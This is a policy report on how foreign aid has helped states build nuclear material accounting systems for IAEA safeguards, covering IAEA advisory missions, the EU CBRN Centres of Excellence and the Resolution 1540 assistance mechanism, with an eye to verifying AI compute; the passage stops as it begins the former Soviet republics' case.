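# Foreign Aid for Nuclear Material Accounting: What Lasted, and What It Implies for AI Compute

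## What a state nuclear accounting system does and who pays to build one

Nuclear material accounting means keeping records of how much uranium, plutonium and thorium a country holds, in what form and where. Nearly every country in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has to do it, including countries with no power reactor and only a little uranium in a university laboratory. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects civilian nuclear programs, checks the records against the material. These checks, called safeguards, are used to show that nobody has diverted declared material from peaceful use and that the country has no undeclared material.

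To keep good records of its nuclear material, a state needs a law, an office with the power to demand figures from plant operators, trained staff, and accurate instruments. Many governments lack some of these. Since the 1980s the IAEA, the United States, Japan, the European Union, Sweden and others have paid for courses, advisers, software and equipment to fill the gaps. The results of that aid are also relevant to AI, because a government that hosts large AI data centers and has a weak regulator would probably need similar help to keep verified records of the advanced chips inside them.

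### Why the state keeps its own books

Article III of the NPT requires each member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. That agreement, as Mutluer explains in *Working together to meet safeguards obligations*, requires the state to set up and maintain its own system of accounting for and control of nuclear material. IAEA documents shorten this to SSAC; the plainer term is state accounting system. The body that runs it, called the safeguards authority, is usually a national office, though some countries, such as Argentina and Brazil, share a regional one.

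The IAEA has enough inspectors to audit accounts of nuclear material, but too few to keep the accounts itself. A booklet from the NNSA, the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons and nonproliferation work, put the number of inspectors at about 220 in the mid-2010s. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. It also has no power over a company or a university inside a country, and only the government can force a plant manager to open a ledger. So the state must report all imports, exports, stocks and flows of nuclear material, along with the design of its facilities, and the IAEA checks whether the report is correct and complete.

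Suppose a container with 20 kg of enriched uranium reaches a fuel plant in March. The operator weighs it, takes a sample to measure the uranium content and enrichment, and records the results in the plant's ledger under the container's number. The operator then sends the entry to the safeguards authority. A capable authority compares it with the import license and the shipper's figures, asks about any discrepancy, and occasionally sends someone to check. It then lists the delivery on an inventory change report, the form a state uses to notify the IAEA of each receipt, shipment or other change in stock. The state has 30 days from the end of the month to send the report, so it must report the March delivery by around the end of April. Two-thirds of states have joined an encrypted web portal for such filings.

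In Vienna, analysts compare the entry with what the exporting state reported for the same container. Later an inspector visits the plant, picks some entries from the ledger and looks for the containers, then picks some containers off the shelf and looks for their entries. The inspector weighs or measures some of them and may send a sample to a laboratory. A tutorial from NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, explains that the state measures its material and reports the results before the IAEA inspects. The inspector therefore always starts from a figure that somebody in the country wrote down. That is why Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called safeguards authorities "the interface between the State and the IAEA" when the agency launched a new aid program for them in 2020.

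### The material balance

The unit of account is the material balance area, which may be a whole reactor, one section of a fuel plant, or a group of hospitals and laboratories with small holdings. The operator must be able to measure whatever crosses the area's boundary and take stock of whatever lies inside. About once a year, the operator carries out a physical inventory taking, which involves stopping or slowing the work, cleaning out the equipment as far as possible, and measuring or counting everything present. The authority then sends the IAEA a list of what the operator found and a material balance report comparing it with the accounting records.

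The comparison is one line of arithmetic:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing physical stock = material unaccounted for

Say a plant starts the year with 100 kg, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg. Its books show 105 kg. At the stocktaking the operator finds 104.7 kg, so:

100 + 20 − 15 − 104.7 = 0.3 kg

The missing 0.3 kg is usually no cause for alarm, because each of the four numbers is a measurement with some error. If the typical error is 0.2 kg on each stock figure and 0.1 kg on the receipts and on the shipments, and the errors are independent, the error on the result is the square root of (0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.32 kg. A remainder of 0.3 kg could easily come from measurement error alone. Some uranium also sticks to pipes and filters or leaves with the waste, where it is hard to measure. An inspector would have more reason to worry if the operator of such a plant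 reported a remainder of exactly zero every year.

One year's figure is therefore weak evidence in either direction, because a theft of 0.3 kg would leave the same remainder as error in the scales. Figures from several years are better evidence. If the remainder is 0.3 kg in each of ten years, the total is 3 kg, while the random error on that total is only about 0.5 kg. The error grows slowly because each year's closing stock is also the next year's opening stock, so errors in measuring it cancel when the years are added together. Chance does not explain a total six times the size of the error. A scale that always reads slightly wrong might explain it, or a slow theft might, and someone then has to find out which.

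A plant's size also matters. At a plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 0.1% would be 8 kg, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one weapon. The IAEA routinely evaluates the balances of all plants that handle more than that amount in bulk form, meaning as powder, liquid or gas. In addition to evaluating balances, it maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

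Much nuclear material is kept as sealed, numbered items, such as reactor fuel assemblies and unopened cans of uranium, rather than in bulk. The operator accounts for it by item counting, which means finding each object, reading its number and checking that the seal is intact. Counting has no measurement error, so the count must match the records exactly, and a missing item means a clerical mistake or a real loss. An item's contents can still change, as when fuel in a running reactor loses uranium and gains plutonium, and the operator then records a calculated figure for both. A country with one small research reactor mostly counts items, so its authority needs careful clerks more than statisticians.

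### States with almost nothing to count

Many countries have only a few items of nuclear material to count, or none. In 1974 the IAEA introduced a standard small quantities protocol for them, which is added to a state's safeguards agreement and suspends many of the duties in it. To qualify, a state must stay under set limits, including one kilogram of plutonium and ten tonnes of natural uranium.

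The original text suspended a state's duty to send the IAEA a first report on all nuclear material in the country, as well as the IAEA's right to verify anything there. The IAEA had to take it on trust that the state had as little as it claimed. In 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors decided that this was a weakness and approved a revised text that restores both the report and the inspections. But each state has to agree to the change, and that has taken more than twenty years. At the end of 2019, 32 states still had the original text in operation. By 30 June 2025, 13 did, and another 86 had the revised one, according to *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the IAEA's yearly report to its General Conference.

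In total, 99 states have a small quantities protocol, more than half of the 191 with safeguards agreements in force. Both versions of the protocol left in place the duty to have an accounting system but removed most of the work that would justify a staff. A full-time safeguards office in such a country would have nothing to do for much of the year, so the job tends to fall to one or two officials in a radiation safety agency or a ministry who have other duties. When one of them changes post, the country may lose all its knowledge of the subject.

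This arrangement ends when a state plans a reactor. The state must then give up its protocol and take on the full set of duties: providing design information, reporting regularly, taking a physical inventory every year, and admitting inspectors. Bolivia and Saudi Arabia both rescinded their protocols in 2024. Both had also entered COMPASS, the IAEA's multi-year package of help for safeguards authorities, Saudi Arabia in the pilot phase and Bolivia in the round that began in 2024.

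### How many systems are weak, and in what respects

The IAEA's published conclusions give only a rough idea. For 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and drew a conclusion for 175 of them. The other 15 all had the original small quantities protocol, and the IAEA no longer draws conclusions for such states. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives the main figures from the implementation report for 2025, which went to the Board in June 2026. The IAEA reached what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use, for 75 states. It was still evaluating 63 others that had also accepted the additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access.

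An evaluation can stay open because the state sends poor data or because the IAEA still has questions about activities the state's records don't cover, so 63 is not the number of weak accounting systems. Ukraine did not receive the broader conclusion because war kept inspectors from material the country had already declared. The IAEA could draw no conclusion about material at several Iranian plants, which the European Union attributed to Iran's refusal to cooperate. Better accounting would not have helped in either case. Aid can supply skills and equipment to a government that wants them, but it can do little when the obstacle is war or a government's unwillingness to cooperate.

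A proper count of weak systems requires the full implementation report, which the IAEA circulates to its Board, publishing only the summary. The detailed edition for 2019 is IAEA (2020). Its figures are seven years old, and some have surely changed, but they show where problems arise between record-keeping and inspection.

Some states had no safeguards authority. Others had one in law, but it lacked resources or technical skill, or was not independent of the operators it was supposed to check. About two dozen countries, a quarter of those with a working small quantities protocol, had no contact person who answered the IAEA's messages. In roughly a quarter of all states, nuclear laws did not cover everything that safeguards require. Ten of those states had at least one facility under safeguards, so the gap mattered in practice.

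In 20 states with at least one facility, the authority had little ability to check operators' figures before sending them to the IAEA. An operator's mistake could therefore be submitted as an official government figure, and the IAEA would be the first to examine it critically. Measurement was in better shape. Operators of bulk plants generally met international standards, but at 21 material balance areas the IAEA saw signs of bias, poor measurement or poor accounting practice, and the balances there showed remainders or trends too large to be explained by chance.

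Some states also reported late or not at all. In 2019, 23 of the states with an additional protocol in force sent none of the declarations it requires, and 16 of those had never sent any. All but two of the 23 had a small quantities protocol. This is consistent with part-time officials handling the work, though the report doesn't give the cause in each state. Inspectors had visa problems in about a tenth of states, and 14% of equipment shipments outside the European Union had customs problems.

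The IAEA wrote that none of this led it to suspect that a state was making weapons. A weak system mostly takes up inspectors' time. For 21 states, they had to put in extra effort to get answers to their questions. The IAEA also found only modest improvement over the preceding years. In 2019 it identified the 19 states that had yet to send a first inventory report or a first declaration, worked out the cause in each, and made a plan to help. By the time of the report, one had sent its declaration and another its inventory report. That is slow progress, given that many of these countries would have very little to list, although it covers less than a year of work.

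### Who pays

In principle, the state pays for its accounting system and the IAEA's regular budget pays for inspections. Help for the state depends largely on voluntary contributions on top of that budget. When the IAEA planned to extend its 2019 effort to states with facilities, it expected to rely mainly on these contributions. By mid-2025, 18 partners supported COMPASS with money, experts or facilities, among them the United States, Russia and the European Commission.

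Donors also run their own programs, which overlap with the IAEA's work. In the year to June 2025, IAEA experts took part in 18 events sponsored by INSEP, the NNSA's safeguards engagement program. Donors also have aims beyond better accounts. *Understanding States' Experience in Safeguards* (Mayhew 2023) describes long-running efforts by the IAEA and groups of states to bring every country into the safeguards agreements and to replace outdated small quantities protocols, partly through training.

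The programs differ most in how much of their effort goes to material accounting. Money budgeted for "nonproliferation assistance" may pay for border detectors or laboratory safety courses and no accounting, so donors' totals are a poor guide to what safeguards authorities received.

| Program | Donor | Began | What it gives | Who receives it | Place of material accounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
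| Safeguards traineeship | IAEA, with several states and the European Commission | 1983 | Nine months of training | Young professionals, 191 from 75 states by mid-2025 | Main purpose, along with other safeguards work |
| Swedish bilateral aid | Sweden | Early 1990s | Advice, training, equipment | Mainly former Soviet states | A main purpose |
| Material protection, control and accounting program | US Department of Energy | Mid-1990s | Security upgrades, measuring equipment, training | Russia and other former Soviet states | Shared with physical security |
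| Assistance under Resolution 1540 | Individual states, through a UN Security Council committee | 2004 | Matching of requests with donors | Any state that asks | Small part |
| ISCN | Japan | 2010 | Courses | Mainly Asian states | Shared with nuclear security |
| CBRN Centres of Excellence | European Union | 2010 | Needs assessments, training, equipment | Partner countries outside the EU | Small part |
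| INSEP | United States (NNSA) | By 2010 | Training and advice | Safeguards authorities of partner states | Main purpose, along with other safeguards work |
| COMPASS | IAEA and 18 partners | 2020 | Legal help, training, IT and equipment in one package | Seven pilot states, then four more from 2024 | Main purpose |

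## Finding out what a state lacks

The IAEA's figures show how many accounting systems have problems, but anyone who wants to help a country has to know what is wrong there. If its reports arrive late, the clerk who fills them in may never have learned the form, the law may not let the authority demand figures from a plant, or the plant may not have replaced a faulty scale. Training would help only with the first of these problems.

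Aid programs have identified what a state lacks in two main ways. The IAEA sends a team of experts to examine the accounting system. The European Union has a country assess itself with a long questionnaire, then helps it turn the answers into a national plan. The EU program covers far more than nuclear material, so its record is mostly evidence about self-assessment as a method.

### Sending in experts

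The IAEA Safeguards and SSAC Advisory Service (ISSAS) began in 2004. Any state with a safeguards agreement can ask for a mission, even if it has no significant nuclear activities. The procedure appears in guidelines that the IAEA (2021) revised after 24 missions. A mission is a peer review rather than an inspection. The team compares the state's system with its safeguards agreement and IAEA guidance, and advises on how to improve it.

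A state should request a mission about a year ahead. Six to nine months before the mission, the team leader normally spends two or three days in the country to agree on what the team will review and which facilities it will visit. The state then assesses itself. For each area, it describes how it meets the IAEA's conditions, lists the gaps, and explains what it is doing about each one, including how much money and staff it has committed. It sends this to the team at least two months before the mission, along with its laws and procedures. The self-assessment is a recent addition, and Bangladesh was the first country to do one, in 2022, according to Yamada's *Fulfilling safeguards obligations with IAEA assistance*.

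The mission itself takes three to seven working days. A team of four to seven people usually includes IAEA staff, outside experts, a lawyer, and a safeguards inspector from a section that does not handle the host country. They review six areas:

- the law and regulations
- material accounting and reporting
- export and import controls
- the authority's information system
- national inspections and help for IAEA inspectors
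- staff, recruitment and training

Accounting and reporting is the most detailed of these, with twelve topics. For each topic, the guidelines give a condition the state should meet, the documents that would prove it, and sample questions. For the material balance, the authority should have set limits on measurement error and on how much material a plant may leave unaccounted for, and prescribed what happens when a plant exceeds them. The reviewers ask which regulation contains the limits, interview staff, and visit a plant to watch the work. They may learn that no such rule exists, or that one exists but the plant has never applied it.

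Reviewers also ask whether the authority can enter a plant at any time and punish violations, whether it is independent of the bodies that run or promote nuclear plants, and whether its budget has kept up with inflation. An official may find it hard to raise these matters with a minister. *IAEA SSAC Advisory Service Missions (ISSAS)*, a page hosted by Indonesia's nuclear regulator, BAPETEN, lists two purposes for the final report. One is to give a state's officials an IAEA-backed document to use as leverage with national decision makers.

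The authority receives a draft within about a month and has another month to comment. At that stage it can correct facts but can't change the recommendations. The final report follows within three months of the mission and includes an action plan with due dates, which the IAEA aims to review every year. If the state wishes, a second team can visit two to four years later. The IAEA also uses the reports in COMPASS. For example, it finished its missions to Cameroon and Ghana in July 2024 and had a workplan for each country by the end of August.

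ISSAS has some limits. The host government chooses which organizations the team evaluates and who sees the report beyond the national authorities concerned, the contributors and the relevant IAEA staff. The IAEA also inspects the country it is advising, so an official might reasonably wonder whether admitting a weakness will bring more inspections. Choosing an inspector from another section eases that worry but probably doesn't remove it.

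The service has also been small. In the 17 years to October 2021, it reached 23 countries, or about one in eight of the states with safeguards agreements. At least four more missions have followed.

### A network built around a questionnaire

The EU launched its CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) Centres of Excellence in May 2010. The centres are mainly networks of officials. The program covers CBRN risks from crime, accidents and nature, including both stolen uranium and Ebola outbreaks.

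Trapp (2017), who sat on four teams that evaluated the program, explains in *The EU's CBRN Centres of Excellence Initiative After Six Years* why the EU built the centres this way. In the years before 2010, donors came to doubt aid that flowed only from giver to receiver, because the results tended not to last without political support in the receiving country. The EU therefore made participation voluntary, kept formal institutions light, and let partner countries identify their own needs and propose projects. It did not put the parts in place in the most logical order, and it changed the method several times.

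Each partner government names a focal point, an official who represents the country in the network. The focal point leads a national team drawn from ministries, regulators, police, customs, health services and universities. Eight regional secretariats, in cities such as Tashkent, Algiers and Manila, form the level above the national teams. The host country appoints the head of each secretariat, and UNICRI, a UN crime research institute, supplies a coordinator. The European Commission hires on-site experts to help the secretariats and national teams, and its Joint Research Centre provides the questionnaire and the staff who guide countries through it.

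The EU budgeted €109 million for its Centres of Excellence for 2009-2013 and €130 million for 2014-2020, a fall from about €22 million a year to €19 million, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Centres of Excellence* (2018). *Sustainability for Capacity Building in CBRN Security*, a later paper by Commission staff (Goulart, Abousahl and colleagues), puts the second period's budget at €156 million. The network now has 63 partner countries and is funded from the EU's general external aid fund, NDICI Global Europe, according to the EU Global Threats programme's page *EU CBRN Risk Mitigation Centres of Excellence*, which does not give a total budget. The contract for on-site experts alone is worth €14.9 million for 2023-2029, according to the EU Global Threats programme.

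Goulart and colleagues describe the questionnaire as having around 300 closed questions in nine sections, which run from legislation and managing authorities through prevention, detection and emergency response to recovery, sustainability and export control. The national team answers the questions with help from Joint Research Centre experts, who can then summarize the gaps and draft a table of actions. The team discusses and ranks the actions, and the government adopts the result as its national action plan. The country owns the answers and decides whether anyone else may see them.

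A closed question can show that a country has a law on nuclear material, but it can't easily show whether the law is any good or whether anyone obeys it.

### The EU auditors' verdict

The European Court of Auditors (2014), the EU's external auditor, first examined the network when it was four years old. It concluded that the centres could help reduce risks from outside the EU but that several parts of the set-up were unfinished, and it made six recommendations. In its 2018 audit, the Court followed up on these recommendations and examined how the work was going in partner countries.

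From February to October 2017, the auditors went through the Commission's records, interviewed officials in Brussels and at UNICRI, and visited Georgia, Jordan and Lebanon, where they spoke to 15 project beneficiaries and three contractors, among others. They also sent written questions to all eight secretariats and to a sample of focal points, EU delegations (the EU's embassies), contractors and EU contact points. Of the 61 recipients, 41 replied.

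The audit's design is decent for finding out how a program runs but weaker for measuring its effects. The auditors visited three countries, all in the EU's neighborhood, and Georgia and Jordan host secretariats, so they probably saw places where the network was more active than usual. The counts of plans and the waiting times cover the whole network and don't depend on those visits.

| Recommendation made in 2014 | Auditors' finding in 2018 |
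|---|---|
| Concentrate money where it matters most for EU security | Not implemented |
| Add technical experts to the regional secretariats | Fully implemented |
| Give EU delegations a larger role | Partially implemented |
| Involve partner countries in starting and carrying out projects | Fully implemented |
| Shorten the time between a proposal and the start of work | Partially implemented; still over 18 months on average |
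| Improve cooperation between the bodies that decide and those that implement | Fully implemented |

By October 2017, nearly all of the 58 partner countries had a focal point, and 46 had a national team. Identifying what each country lacked had gone much more slowly. Only 26 countries had finished the questionnaire and 18 had an action plan, and four of those plans had been written without the EU's method. No country in Central Asia, the Gulf, or North Africa and the Sahel had finished a plan.

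The European Court of Auditors found several causes. The exercise was voluntary and needed political will, and some governments were too unstable to plan. But countries that wanted to go ahead waited an average of 19 months for a workshop, counted from their request or their previous workshop. A country that waited that long for both the questionnaire workshop and the plan workshop would need more than three years to finish. The Joint Research Centre cut its staff time for the program from 200 person-months in 2015 to 105 in 2017, which left less than two person-months a year for each partner country. Over roughly the same period, the EU kept admitting countries to the program, 15 since the first audit.

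In its reply, the Commission blamed a general policy of staff cuts. It also argued that the queue was a good sign, because countries that had at first hesitated to share sensitive information now wanted to take part. It called the program "a bit a victim of its own success." This is plausible, since countries are unlikely to queue for a service they distrust. But a ministry that assembles its experts and then hears nothing for a year and a half may lose interest, and some of those experts will have moved to other jobs. The Commission promised more money and staff for workshops in 2018 and 2019. The EU Global Threats programme reports that the on-site experts have supported up to 35 workshops since 2023, but that count doesn't show how many countries finished a plan.

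The auditors also criticized the questionnaire for lacking any concept of risk and giving countries too little guidance on which gaps mattered most. National teams did not always include experts from all the fields the questions covered, so some people were presumably answering questions outside their own field. The Commission replied that each country chooses its own team, and agreed to add a risk assessment. Goulart and colleagues later described such an assessment, which countries may carry out between the questionnaire and the plan.

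### What happened to the money

A finished plan didn't guarantee help either. The Commission funded regions' proposals first come, first served, without any test of risk. It said this gave priority to the most mature proposals and encouraged active regions. This is a reasonable way to avoid paying for projects that never start, but it also favors governments organized enough to write a good proposal, which usually aren't the ones with the weakest systems.

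The European Court of Auditors and the Commission never agreed on where the money should go. The regions that posed the most direct risks to the EU received 43% of project funding, which the Court thought was too little. The Commission answered that diseases such as Ebola came from outside the EU's neighborhood, and that a program relying on partners' requests could not force topics on them without losing their trust.

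The auditors found only three projects that concentrated on identifying a country's CBRN facilities and the material in them. This finding bears most directly on material accounting, because a country can't account for material without knowing where it is. The Commission's own experts had recommended finding and securing the material as a first step. When countries chose for themselves, they mostly asked for other help, such as training and equipment for emergency crews. These may have been real needs, and a crew knows when it lacks protective suits. A missing inventory is easier to overlook because it causes no trouble until someone asks for the inventory.

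Some countries also had trouble turning what they knew into something a donor could use. In West Africa, focal points found that contractors were proposing activities that did not fit local needs, because the terms of reference had been too vague. The region hired local experts to identify those needs, and based two later proposals on their findings. In Southeast Asia, national experts met in 2016 and produced seven project proposals, but these needed so much revision that the EU decided to send an on-site expert.

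Georgia did better with a plan written without the EU questionnaire. The plan contained 30 priorities and 118 specific measures, and the government invited donors to a yearly meeting about it. In November 2017, two EU countries offered help based on Georgia's needs, and a large donor from outside the EU announced that it would align all its future CBRN aid with the plan. The government's willingness to write a specific list and use it seems to have mattered more than the method.

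Projects delivered at least some of what they had promised, including courses, handbooks, equipment and draft laws. But most projects the auditors examined had no arrangements for sustaining their results, and only a few training activities continued after the project ended. The Commission offered little in reply beyond the hope that greater involvement of EU delegations would help. It accepted the criticism that it had no good indicators of results. All the project evaluations were desk reviews, and one third remained unfinished for lack of documents.

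The auditors nevertheless concluded that the program had helped reduce CBRN risks. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that it was impossible to assess whether countries' capacities had improved, because the program lacked clear objectives and indicators. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that the EU had got officials from different ministries to meet and delivered most of its courses and equipment.

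The European Commission's *Evaluation of CBRN risk mitigation interventions* (2025) covered eight projects from between 2015 and 2023, with visits to 13 countries and more than 75 interviews. It found that letting countries ask for what they wanted had strengthened their sense of ownership, but that continuity often depended on the individual serving as focal point. Results lasted best where the country had built them into its own systems and budget. Some national action plans were so weak that projects had to rely on international standards instead. In those cases self-assessment had failed at its main task, and the projects ended up using the kind of external standard that ISSAS uses from the start.

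### How little of it was nuclear accounting

The 2018 audit lists the program's 66 projects. Only one has "safeguards" in its title, a master's program in Thailand on nuclear safety, security and safeguards that ran from December 2012 to March 2016. Its budget was €624,451, about half of one percent of the roughly €110 million budgeted for all the listed projects.

Seven projects, with combined budgets of about €9.7 million, dealt only with radiological and nuclear matters. Nearly a third of that money was for a single project on export controls, and the other projects were mainly about nuclear security, forensics and detection. A few of the broader projects may have touched on accounting, such as a €400,000 project on information systems for regulated CBRN materials, and the questionnaire includes national inventories among its many topics. But a state could take part in the network for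 years without improving its nuclear accounts. The EU pays for nuclear safety aid through a separate program, which EU auditors reviewed in 2026.

### Which method finds more

Self-assessment works well for things that officials already know, such as how many people their authority employs and whether it has a law. Answering the questions together can also introduce officials to colleagues in other ministries whom they will need later. A government is also more likely to pay for a plan that its own people wrote.

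A questionnaire works badly for faults that officials cannot see. In an authority that can barely check operators' figures, an official could truthfully answer that every operator measures its material and reports on time. If a plant's scale reads 1% low, the official will not know, and the answers will show no gap. A visiting expert who has worked with such scales would ask when the plant last tested it against a known weight.

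Officials may also have reasons to understate or exaggerate what their state lacks. Admitting a gap can be embarrassing, while exaggerating one may get them equipment. Keeping the answers confidential reduces the embarrassment but not the incentive to exaggerate.

Outside reviewers are better at finding honest mistakes than at finding things a government wants to hide. They come by invitation, go where the host has agreed, and leave within about seven working days. A government with a secret would be unlikely to invite them. Finding undeclared material is a job for IAEA inspectors, who have legal rights of access that advisory teams lack.

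For nuclear accounting, the sequence the IAEA adopted in 2021 looks better than self-assessment or outside review alone. The state writes down what it thinks is wrong, and outside reviewers then check that account against documents and practice. If they find a serious gap that the state did not list, they also learn something about the authority's skills. The case for this sequence still rests mostly on reasoning, because mission reports and questionnaires are confidential unless the country releases them, and the public cannot count how often a team found something that officials had missed.

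Both methods also depend on the country asking for them. A country that doesn't answer the IAEA's messages is unlikely to request a mission or volunteer for a 300-question exercise. The IAEA had to approach the states that had never sent a first report or declaration. For a country with little nuclear material, a few phone calls from the IAEA may be more useful than a full diagnosis.

Countries that do take part can end up with too many assessments of their needs. Amiranashvili (2026), in *International Cooperation in the Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Field*, reviewed official documents and found EU partner countries working on several strategies at once: the EU's action plan, an IAEA plan for nuclear security, another for Resolution 1540 (the UN Security Council's rules on keeping weapons materials from non-state actors), and US-supported counterproliferation strategies.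 Amiranashvili argues for one national plan to satisfy all of them. A safeguards office with two part-time officials would find that easier, but each donor would have to accept a list of needs that someone else had helped write.

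## Matching requests with donors and dividing the work

A state that knows what it lacks still has to find someone to supply it. Donors choose their own projects, so several may offer the same popular course while nobody replaces a faulty scale. Two programs tried to prevent this in different ways. Under Resolution 1540, a state sends a request to a committee in New York, which circulates it to possible donors and waits for one to volunteer. In the former Soviet republics in the 1990s, the IAEA worked out a list of needs with each government and had donors divide the list among themselves.

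### Asking for help under Resolution 1540

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to police its borders, control exports, and outlaw efforts by terrorists and other non-state actors to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Paragraph 3(a) also requires each state to "account for and secure" weapons-related items in production, use, storage and transport. For uranium and plutonium, this overlaps with the accounting that the NPT requires, but NPT safeguards are meant to detect a government diverting its own material, while Resolution 1540 is mainly about theft.

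The resolution has no deadline, so technically no state is ever in breach for being late, as the legal scholar Masahiko Asada points out in *Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004)*, published by the Asia-Pacific policy network APLN. Asada adds that the duties are vague, and that many developing countries with little experience of export controls would not know what laws to write. The Council expected some states to need help, and in 2008 it urged the 1540 Committee, made up of Council members, to match requests for aid with offers.

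UNICRI describes the procedure in a guide for governments. An official downloads a template and fills in the kind of help the country wants, the main aim, the relevant paragraphs of the resolution, and any related aid the country has already received. The country's mission in New York then sends the form to the Committee's chair with a diplomatic note. The Committee helps with paperwork, such as drafting a national report or an action plan. If the country needs a new law, equipment or training, the Committee acts as a clearing house and looks for a state or organization willing to help.

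In 2023 Madagascar asked the Committee for help in carrying out the resolution. It had already held workshops in 2019 and 2022, with outside money and advice, to write two successive action plans. In February 2024 the armed forces minister wrote that Madagascar had "not received any specific response" and wanted to renew the request. In December the Permanent Mission of Madagascar to the United Nations (2024) asked again, more than 20 months after the country's first note to the Committee. It added that parts of the action plan were behind schedule and that the country was short of technical staff and equipment.

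Madagascar's three request forms may partly explain the lack of response. They sought help for six ministries, including the one responsible for the national nuclear science institute. Madagascar ticked the box for accounting for and securing materials, along with many of the others, but described no accounting task. It asked for money to hire experts who would help review its laws and draw up a list of controlled goods, as well as training for officials and visits to countries with good practices. It gave no costs, dates or numbers of trainees, though the template has no separate fields for them. A donor who wanted to help with nuclear accounting would have had to write back to ask what help Madagascar needed.

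### How often a request leads to help

The 1540 Committee's own assessment suggests that Madagascar's case was not unusual. According to the Committee's *2016 Comprehensive Review* (2016), a background paper for a public consultation, 59 states and two regional organizations asked for help between 2004 and April 2016. States in Eastern Europe and the Asia-Pacific mostly wanted training, equipment, and help with export and border controls. Latin American states mostly wanted training and help with laws. Most African requests covered everything in the resolution. States generally did not single out nuclear, chemical or biological weapons in their requests, so no one can say how many wanted help with nuclear accounting.

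The Committee recorded 45 positive responses, an average of more than three per request. That average makes sense only for the period after 2011, when about 14 requests came in. It also overstates how well the mechanism worked, because in most responses the donor pointed to a project already under way or attached conditions, usually about money. The Committee knew of "very few examples" in which a donor had addressed the specific request and then delivered the help. It concluded that its matchmaking had "shown clear limitations" in responding on time.

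Requests have continued to arrive slowly. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, counted 31 from April 2011 to February 2021, or about three a year. UNICRI's guide shows 29 requests from Africa, the Asia-Pacific and Latin America as of June 2024. Five new ones arrived in 2025, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025).

| | April 2016 | November 2025 |
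|---|---|---|
| States offering help | 47 | 46 |
| Organizations offering help | 16 | 20 |
| States that had answered a request | 9 | Not given |
| Organizations that had answered a request | 8 | Not given |
| National action plans submitted | 24 | 48 |

The mechanism has far more registered providers (66) than new requests (five in a year). But registering takes a government almost no effort, and in 2016 four-fifths of the registered states had never answered a request.

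The Committee publishes requests and offers on its website, but it does not appear to publish how many requests donors met or how long that took. Its 2022 comprehensive review found that states had carried out 56% of the resolution's measures, about 6 points more than in 2016. The Stimson Center's *UNSCR 1540 at 20 Years* (2024) explains that this is the share of data fields filled in across all countries. It doesn't measure whether a law works. It also isn't evidence about matching, because a new law raises the figure by the same amount whether or not the state had foreign help writing it.

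The Committee's records probably understate how much aid countries received. Its experts knew of several programs in states that had asked for help, but nobody had officially told the Committee about most of them. A state may therefore get help from a neighbor or from the IAEA while its request to the Committee goes unanswered. The records do suggest that the Committee seldom arranged the help itself.

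### Why requests fail

Donors most readily blame vague drafting. The 1540 Committee reported in 2016 that many requests were not specific or technically sound enough for donors to consider. Few states used the template the committee had offered since 2007. The Stimson Center describes governments that could not get beyond "high-level, generic statements of need," and it built a public database of aid programs partly in response.

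Better drafting would help, but it is hard for a government that has no specialists, and the states that most need an expert are the least able to describe the one they need. In an October 2020 policy memo, the Stimson Center noted that each donor typically has its own rules for proposals, often with technical criteria. A ministry that approaches four donors may have to write four different proposals. The Committee can help with drafting, but a donor must still agree to meet the request.

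The Committee cannot pay for the work. A UN trust fund has covered outreach, including visits to states and national round tables, but the Committee reported in 2016 that the fund had not paid for more specific technical projects. The Committee suggested setting money aside for selected projects run by international organizations. This would have helped states that wanted to meet their obligations but "might not constitute a priority for donor States." The Committee revised the mechanism in November 2024 to share requests and process replies faster, but the chair did not mention a new fund when describing the change a year later.

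Donors also favor some countries over others. The aid programs that the Committee's experts knew of were concentrated in a limited number of states, and many developing countries received little. A donor worried about smuggling will probably prefer a country with a busy port or a nearby conflict to one with a few sealed sources in a hospital. That may be a sensible use of the donor's money, but it means a country can submit a well-prepared request and still get nothing.

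The 1540 Committee was slow even to change the procedure. According to its public log, *Committee meetings*, members discussed the assistance mechanism in August 2021, took up a draft of new procedures in August 2023, and were still debating how to process requests in February 2024. They approved the revision more than three years after the August 2021 discussion. The log then lists no meetings between early December 2024 and mid-June 2025. In August 2025, according to the United Nations, the Committee was still working to approve a program of work due to end the following January.

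Little had improved by March 2026. The Council had not decided who would chair the Committee, and only six of the Committee's nine expert posts were filled, according to Security Council Report (2026), an organization that follows the Council's work. The UK, as vice-chair, got the Committee to adopt a program of work under a procedure that lets any member block a decision by objecting.

Bringing the parties together in person may work better than circulating forms. In April 2016 the African Union and the Committee held a conference in Addis Ababa, where 12 of the 16 African states that had requested aid could meet possible donors one to one. The Committee called it the first genuine platform for matchmaking, but did not report how many agreements followed. In February 2026 the Organization of American States brought donors and agencies together in Washington to identify gaps and pending requests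 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN disarmament office, reports on that meeting and on two of the office's own. In March, UN bodies discussed sharing costs because money was scarcer and competition for it had grown. They also noted that their different financial and administrative rules made joint work harder. In May, coordinators from several regions met for the first time to look for cheaper ways to deliver aid. These meetings might reduce duplication, but it is too early to tell whether any pending request has been met as a result.

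### The plans for the former Soviet republics

The breakup of the Soviet Union left nuclear facilities in new countries that lacked the institutions to oversee them. The IAEA listed 20 power reactors in Ukraine, a breeder reactor and a fuel plant in Kazakhstan, and a small research reactor in Latvia. These countries had joined the NPT or intended to, and needed accounting systems before the IAEA could inspect their facilities properly.

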